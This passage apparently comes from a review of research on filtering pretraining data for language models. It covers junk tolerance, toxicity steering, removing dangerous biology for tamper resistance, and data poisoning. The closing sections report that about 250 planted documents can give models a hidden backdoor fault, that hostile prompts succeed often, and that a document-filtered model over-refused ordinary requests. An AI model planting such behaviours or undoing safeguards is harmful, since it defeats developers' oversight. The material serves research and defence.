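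Why rejected pages help matters for the argument about diversity. If they help because they contain information, a filter discards useful information. If they help only by making memorization harder, a developer might get the same benefit from higher weight decay or synthetic text. Mohri's team tuned the weight decay for each model, so reduced memorization is probably not the whole explanation, but they leave the question open.

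The results don't contradict those of Fang's team. Repeating good text works better than training once on worse text when the training budget is limited, but with a nearly unlimited budget, the model eventually learns nothing more from the good text.

### How far the result might scale

To estimate how much computation the full crawl would need, Mohri and colleagues drew larger samples and recorded when unfiltered text overtook text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. The results for the billion-parameter model were roughly as follows.

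| Unfiltered sample | Epochs needed to overtake | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grew about 150-fold. A bigger model needs fewer epochs, but one that is too small may never reach that point. With 80 million parameters, this happened on the smallest sample but not on the largest. The loss can start to rise again beyond about 100 epochs, so very long training can't make up for a small model.

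The researchers extended these trends to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, using the standard estimate that training takes 6 × M × N arithmetic operations. They made one projection with training fixed at 600 tokens per parameter and another with it fixed at four epochs. The crossing point was near 10^30 operations in both, about 2,000 times their best current estimate for the largest pretraining runs, 5 × 10^26. They also cite a forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030.

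The two versions describe very different models, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for some 40 epochs of the crawl. At four epochs, the same number of operations would train a model with more than 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times as large, and it covers only the RefinedWeb rules. A better filter could move the crossing point further away.

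Duplicates are another uncertainty. A small random sample contains far fewer copies of the same page than the full crawl. Mohri's team doubts that this changes the general conclusion. But Fang's team found a steep rise in near-copies, which suggests that a developer might still want to remove duplicates even if every other filter became unnecessary.

Filtering still saves a great deal of computation at present budgets, as Mohri and colleagues say. Their result weakens the idea that low-quality pages harm models, and suggests that these pages mostly waste computation.

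### Adding junk on purpose

Even if web pages that filters reject do no lasting harm, worse text might. Mohri and colleagues tested two kinds. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight letters and strung them together in random order. For the second, they took additional pages from the crawl and shuffled all their words. They used up to eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

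Models with 15 million parameters did worse when either kind of junk was in their training data, whatever the amount. The gap was smaller for larger models. At 330 million parameters, the models trained on shuffled pages overtook the model trained without them after about 11 billion tokens. The only exception was the model with eight times as much shuffled text, which was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

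Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together and because these pages were new to the model. For example, "Paris of is France capital the" still puts "Paris" near "France". Random strings carry no such information. They had little effect on large models, and a small amount even improved the loss, perhaps by discouraging memorization.

Shuffled text did harm only at the start of a document. The team measured the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, trained with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text, on only the opening of each document. The model's advantage shrank as the opening got shorter and disappeared at the first token. After a few words, the model can detect whether the text is shuffled and adjust its predictions, but before the first word it has no evidence and must split its probability between ordinary openings and random words. A larger model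 would have the same problem, though it hardly matters in practice because users rarely ask a model to predict without any preceding text.

Text that looks fine but is wrong would do more damage. A model trained on many pages that say the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that, and more capacity won't help. To find out how common such text is, the researchers searched the crawl for pages that matched questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and had GPT-5 mini judge them. For questions on world religions, they found an average of 5.9 pages that supported the right answer and none that contradicted it. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. They chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search easier, so the results could be worse for contested topics such as diets or vaccines.

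An appendix works out when a filter would help in such cases. The model there predicts an answer by a weighted vote among training texts, in which texts more similar to the question count for more. The filter then reduces the error by

gain = −ln(P + (1 − P) × W / R).

The gain from filtering depends on the right answer's share of the vote among similar texts before filtering. Suppose a filter keeps half of the similar texts with the right answer and a quarter of those with wrong answers. If the right answer's share starts at 0.9, the filter raises it by only 0.05, because there was little to correct. If the share starts at 0.5, the same filter raises it by 0.17. A filter that keeps wrong texts twice as often as right ones lowers the right answer's share.

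This makes the argument against filtering precise, although the researchers don't apply it to typing errors. If a model treats only equally careless texts as similar to a misspelled question, a strict filter may remove nearly all of the similar texts that contain the right answer. R then approaches zero, and the prediction gets worse unless W falls as fast. If the model also treats correctly spelled texts as similar, edited pages can supply the answer and the filter doesn't cause this harm. The outcome therefore depends on how well the model connects different spellings, which loss on clean text doesn't measure.

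### Why a large model can absorb bad text

A second theoretical model, from Mohri and colleagues, addresses the effect of size. They suggest that a large network can process bad text with components that don't interact with those it uses for good text, while a small network has to use some of the same components for both. They illustrate this with a very simple network, which multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix to produce a list of output numbers. The matrix has a limited rank, r, which is the number of independent patterns it can represent.

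The training data come from k tasks. Each needs one pattern, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so it is always possible to tell them apart. One can think of one task as English prose and another as spam. The lowest possible error is then

error = σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + unavoidable noise.

The singular values σ measure the strength of each independent pattern in the combined data, from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns. The best network of rank r captures only the r strongest patterns. If r is at least ρ, the network captures every pattern, and the tasks don't interfere with one another.

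Suppose a network is trained on two equally difficult tasks with unrelated outputs, and that 80% of the examples are spam and 20% are prose. A pattern's squared strength is then proportional to how often it occurs, so the values are 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for prose. A network of rank 1 learns the spam and fails completely at prose, unless the spam is filtered out. A network of rank 2 learns both, so filtering makes no difference to how well it learns prose.

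This fits the experiments well, including the failure of the 15-million-parameter models. It also explains the exception at the first token, where the inputs can't be told apart. But the theoretical model assumes unlimited data, and bad text can at best be harmless under it, so it doesn't explain why shuffled or rejected pages improved large models.

### Evidence that junk takes up room

A contrary result comes from experiments on how many facts a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers so that they could calculate how much information a model had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

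They then added seven tokens of junk for every token of useful text. The model was still trained on each useful fact 100 times, so it lost no useful text, but its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. A model with 100 million parameters would go from storing about 100 million bits of useful facts to about 5 million.

Longer training reduced the damage, much as it did in Mohri's experiments. The factor fell to 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. But these figures are relative to a model trained on each fact only 100 times, without junk, so even ten times as much exposure didn't fully make up for the junk. This is a problem for rare facts, which may appear only a few times in the whole crawl.

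The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Mohri's team measured average loss, which depends mostly on common words and phrases, so a model could forget many obscure birthdays with little effect on it. The biography test is also artificial and measures only memorized facts, so the factor of 20 shouldn't be applied to reading comprehension or grammar.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a way to reduce this loss of capacity without filtering. When they put a special token in front of every useful text, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Web addresses could serve the same purpose, since a model can learn by itself that pages from wikipedia.org tend to contain facts worth storing. A developer who worries about losing dialects and careless writing could therefore label forum posts with their source instead of deleting them. The experiments did not test whether models trained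 this way cope better with such writing.

### Random noise in small models

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text mixed with random tokens. Such noise occurs in real crawls when software decodes a page incorrectly. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by about 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Part of this small rise came from training on less real text in the same number of steps.

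Their explanation resembles the low-rank model. Random tokens never look like real sentences, so learning to predict one need not disturb the prediction of the other. Ru and colleagues also tested the models on text from Wikipedia and scientific papers, where the models trained with noise did slightly better than the one trained on clean data. They suggest that noise may improve robustness. If so, it is robustness to a change of source, since the test text was intact.

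Low loss doesn't guarantee good performance on tasks. The same team also trained a model on data with noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, which raised the loss less than evenly spread noise did. When they trained a simple linear classifier on this model's internal representations, average accuracy on four tasks was 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on clean data. But with a slightly more complex classifier, both models scored about 71%, so the information was apparently still there but harder to extract.

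Noise can also make a training run fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. In some runs the loss diverged, rising sharply instead of falling. The risk depended strongly on the type and amount of noise and on the size of the model. Filtering may therefore be worthwhile for stability alone, even if the text it removes would do little harm in a run that succeeds.

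Another approach is to prepare the model for noise before pretraining. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues first trained models on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters. These sequences look like gibberish but have hidden regularities. They then pretrained the models as usual on C4, with some of the passages replaced by random tokens. A billion-parameter model that first trained on 65 million tokens of the synthetic sequences reached the same final loss as one that hadn't, using up to 49% less natural text.

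The preparation seems to affect how models treat noise later. Unprepared models increasingly used earlier random tokens to predict later ones, which is useless, and prepared models did this less. But much of the benefit was unrelated to noise, based on the billion-parameter models' perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

| | No noise | 15% noise | Increase |
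|---|---|---|---|
| Without preparation | 113.7 | 159.7 | 40% |
| With preparation | 76.5 | 94.2 | 23% |

The prepared model was already far better without noise, and adding noise hurt it less. The first row also shows that noise can do a lot of harm when training is short. Perplexity rose by 40%, much more than Ru's results would suggest, although the tests and models differ.

### Ignoring bad text and understanding it

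All of these experiments measure training-noise tolerance, meaning how well a model handles ordinary text after training on noisy or repeated text. None of them corrupts the test questions, so none shows that a model trained on unfiltered text copes better with misspelled input. The "robustness" in the title of the pre-pre-training paper refers to loss on clean text. Fang's 22 tasks and the German benchmarks are also standard tests, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might remove abilities that such tests don't detect.

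Robustness to bad training text may not make a model robust to misspelled questions. In Mohri's low-rank model and in Ru's explanation, a network tolerates bad text by distinguishing it from good text and keeping the two separate. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token makes that separation easier. To understand a misspelled question, a model must instead connect "definately" with everything it has learned about "definitely". Srivastava and Chiang found signs of such connections in models trained with random letter changes. Training on random strings and shuffled pages does not encourage a model to form them.

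Unfiltered web text might make a model more robust to misspellings, because it contains real ones in sentences that otherwise make sense. It also contains a lot of spam, and a model that learns to distinguish spam from other text could in principle treat a carelessly typed question as spam and answer it badly. The experiments described here can't distinguish between these possibilities. They do remove one argument for strict filtering, that a large model needs it to learn well from the web, so developers with enough computing power are freer to keep informal writing if it proves useful.

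## Filtering toxic and dangerous text, and resistance to hostile input

Developers also filter for reasons other than quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing not-safe-for-work content and unnecessary personal data from the pretraining corpus of a recent language model. The model then went through separate safety training. A user who accidentally misspells a question wants a good answer, but a hostile user may want an abusive or dangerous one that the developer would like the model to withhold. Removing toxic language from the training data seems to make models harder to control, while removing a dangerous subject can make them harder to misuse.

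### What a model learns from toxic text

After pretraining, developers usually try to suppress a model's toxic output. If the model was trained on very little toxic text, it may represent toxicity vaguely and mix it up with other concepts. Suppression would then miss some of the toxicity and damage unrelated abilities.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give this idea a precise form. A model represents a feature of a text, such as its topic or tone, as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions must overlap. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature j:

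entanglement(i) = max |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. Their overlap is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. If the directions for toxicity and sarcasm overlap by 0.5, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it half a unit away from sarcasm.

They first tested this on a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

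For a more realistic test, they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They varied the 4chan share of the corpus from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic statements as the share rose, which agrees with the finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that toxicity filters weaken this ability. A moderate amount of 4chan text also raised scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

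To see how the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output and measured how well it separated toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. Those are the heads that matter for steering, a method that shifts the output of selected heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

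The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which had the least toxic output after steering. Each pair gives the C4 model's result first. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how much worse each method makes the models at predicting ordinary text.

| Method of detoxification | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
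|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4, 49.5 | 31.2, 46.1 | 2.60, 2.62 |
| Asking the model to be respectful | 32.1, 29.1 | 31.0, 24.8 | 2.62, 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3, 16.3 | 24.8, 20.1 | 2.63, 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3, 8.2 | 20.4, 14.3 | 2.72, 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8, 2.6 | 13.3, 7.1 | 2.88, 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3, 37.6 | 28.0, 25.8 | 2.68, 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 38.9, 27.5 | 29.7, 13.0 | 2.71, 2.73 |

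Without detoxification, the 4chan model was the more toxic of the two, but it was the less toxic with any of the detoxification methods. Its advantage is clearest with weak steering, which increased both models' loss by the same small amount.

Strong steering is harder to judge because it raised the 4chan model's perplexity on ordinary text by about 84%, compared with 32% for the C4 model. This fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, since steering along a cleaner direction should do less damage. A fairer comparison uses models with similar loss, pairing medium steering for the 4chan model with strong steering for the C4 model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

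Li and colleagues also tried 200 hostile prompts designed to make the models produce harmful answers. Without steering, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time with the C4 model and 82% with the 4chan model, so training on toxic text gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That gap of 15 prompts could be chance. Strong steering also makes a model's writing much worse, which may by itself prevent some harmful answers.

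The experiment also doesn't show why the 4chan data helped. The 4chan models trained on more text in total, and the posts are more informal and careless than C4 text, as well as more abusive. Adding posts from a politer forum instead would have shown whether toxicity itself mattered. Giving the resulting models misspelled questions might also have been a useful test of the wider argument about filtering.

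### Removing a dangerous subject

Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone can download the model and train it further. Safety training offers little protection for these open-weight models, because a hostile user can undo it. Their developers need tamper resistance, which is measured by how much further training someone needs to give the model an ability its developer tried to withhold.

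Tamper resistance is nearly the reverse of corruption robustness. A model is robust to corruption if it keeps its abilities when the input contains errors, such as typos. It is tamper-resistant if it still lacks a particular ability after someone has modified the model itself. Ignorance of a subject therefore counts as a failure when measuring corruption robustness but as a success when measuring tamper resistance.

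O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering can create this kind of ignorance. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, or 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. They trained the filtered models on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

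The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. They first had to clean up the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option version. On questions where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They did not do noticeably worse on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

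The team then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over 10,000 steps, but their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text undid those safeguards, but it left the filtered models' ignorance of the subject unchanged.

However, filtering affects only what a model remembers from training. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps of further training isn't much for a determined attacker. They expect good training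 text on the subject to be harder to get than computing power.

### How strong the protection is

Two follow-up studies from 2026 use medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Filtering helps in both, but their results on how long the protection lasts are less reassuring.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases in them (token filtering). An article about farming may contain one sentence on a disease, and document filtering either removes the whole article or leaves the sentence in. For the largest models, document filtering made learning medicine from the corpus about 30 times less compute-efficient, while token filtering made it more than 7,000 times less compute-efficient. Both effects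 grew with model size.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose an ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering.

The document filter looks even weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). The paper removed the most medical 20% of a corpus and measured how much medical text a model then needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens.

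The difference from O'Brien's 300 million tokens is probably largely due to how the results were measured. Predicting medical prose depends a good deal on style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, while O'Brien's team asked about specific facts. The models also differ in size and subject. Still, the comparison shows that resistance to 300 million tokens is a result from one test rather than a general property of filtered models.

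Glarou and Jaggi's remedy is to use some of the removed documents during pretraining. Every 50 steps, they adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting those documents. The amount of text needed to catch up rose about 20-fold, from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. Performance on biology questions suffered somewhat more than with filtering alone, and the effect on medicine was far larger. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a related idea. They added documents containing false biology to the corpus, but this often raised the model's score on the real questions.

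### Why toxicity and knowledge differ

Li's results suggest keeping toxic text in the training data, while O'Brien's suggest removing text about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think both can be right, because toxicity is a tendency, while dangerous biology requires specific knowledge. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words it has read in thousands of harmless sentences, so filtering can't remove everything it needs to write one. It can't work out the result of an obscure experiment that way. Such facts appear in few documents, and once those are removed, the model has little information from which to infer them.

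Rathi and Radford's work on refusals partly supports this distinction. They trained models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The models that had never seen medical tokens declined twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. This seems to contradict the claim that a model must be trained on a subject before it can be taught to avoid it. Their explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar vocabulary. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because the words in a toxic sentence are mostly familiar.

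But the model trained with document filtering did badly at the same task, declining ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a filter meant to remove knowledge can also make a model harder to control, depending on how precisely it selects text.

A model that has learned to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse a misspelled question about gardening, because typos break words into unfamiliar tokens. Rathi and Radford didn't test misspelled questions, so this is only a guess, but a safety filter could reduce corruption robustness this way without removing any misspelled text.

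Another 2026 result complicates the advice to leave toxic text in and deal with it later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining meant to improve a model's behaviour had effects that lasted through later training, including training on harmless questions and code. Bad tendencies from pretraining may last too. Li's 4chan model was more toxic until someone intervened, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the intervention.

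### Documents that someone planted

People can deliberately publish text to change the models that train on it, which is known as data poisoning. This gives developers a reason to filter web crawls that is unrelated to the average quality of the text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger training corpus did not dilute the effect of planted documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that grew in proportion to model size. About 250 planted documents were enough to give every size of model a hidden fault, although 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

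The fault was harmless, making the model produce nonsense under a particular condition, and the researchers didn't test whether it would survive realistic safety training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar fault. The number 250 isn't fixed either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

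The finding still limits what one can conclude from Mohri and colleagues' result that large models tolerate junk. A model that can keep bad text separate from good text might also store a planted behaviour that never shows up in ordinary use and would barely affect average loss.

Filtering reduces the number of planted documents that reach the model by discarding most pages of the same kind, not by recognizing the planted ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted comments on web pages and passed the extracted text through a standard set of filters. About 5.5% of the pages survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. A developer who dropped the filters would therefore let in about 18 times as many planted pages, along with many more ordinary ones. If the number of planted documents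 matters more than their share of the training data, the extra ordinary pages would be little help.

Fine-tuning can remove most of the effect of text planted in the training data. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%.

Well-presented falsehoods pass quality filters more easily. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined code from a service that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to web crawlers. Two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public set of code filters accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code, because the filters check form rather than correctness. Material from this service and similar tools has already entered Common Crawl. A stricter quality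 threshold might well remove a truthful forum post with spelling mistakes and keep neat but incorrect code.

### Matching the filter to the risk

The effect of a filter on safety depends on which text it removes and which kind of robustness the developer needs.

| Text removed | Likely benefit | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Less toxic output before safety training | Weaker recognition of toxicity, and less effective detoxification |
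| Documents on a narrow dangerous subject | Greater tamper resistance | Some loss in neighbouring subjects, and poorer control of refusals in one experiment |
| Pages with low quality scores | Fewer planted documents of the kinds that score badly | Loss of dialects and informal writing, with little protection against polished falsehoods |

The case for filtering is strongest when a developer wants the model to lack some narrow technical knowledge. Such a filter should also do little harm to corruption robustness, because it removes text by subject and leaves in careless writing about everything else. Toxicity filters pose more risk to corruption robustness because, like C4's blocklist, they can remove dialect along with abuse. Developers would guard against planted documents better by checking where text came from and whether it is true than by raising the quality threshold.
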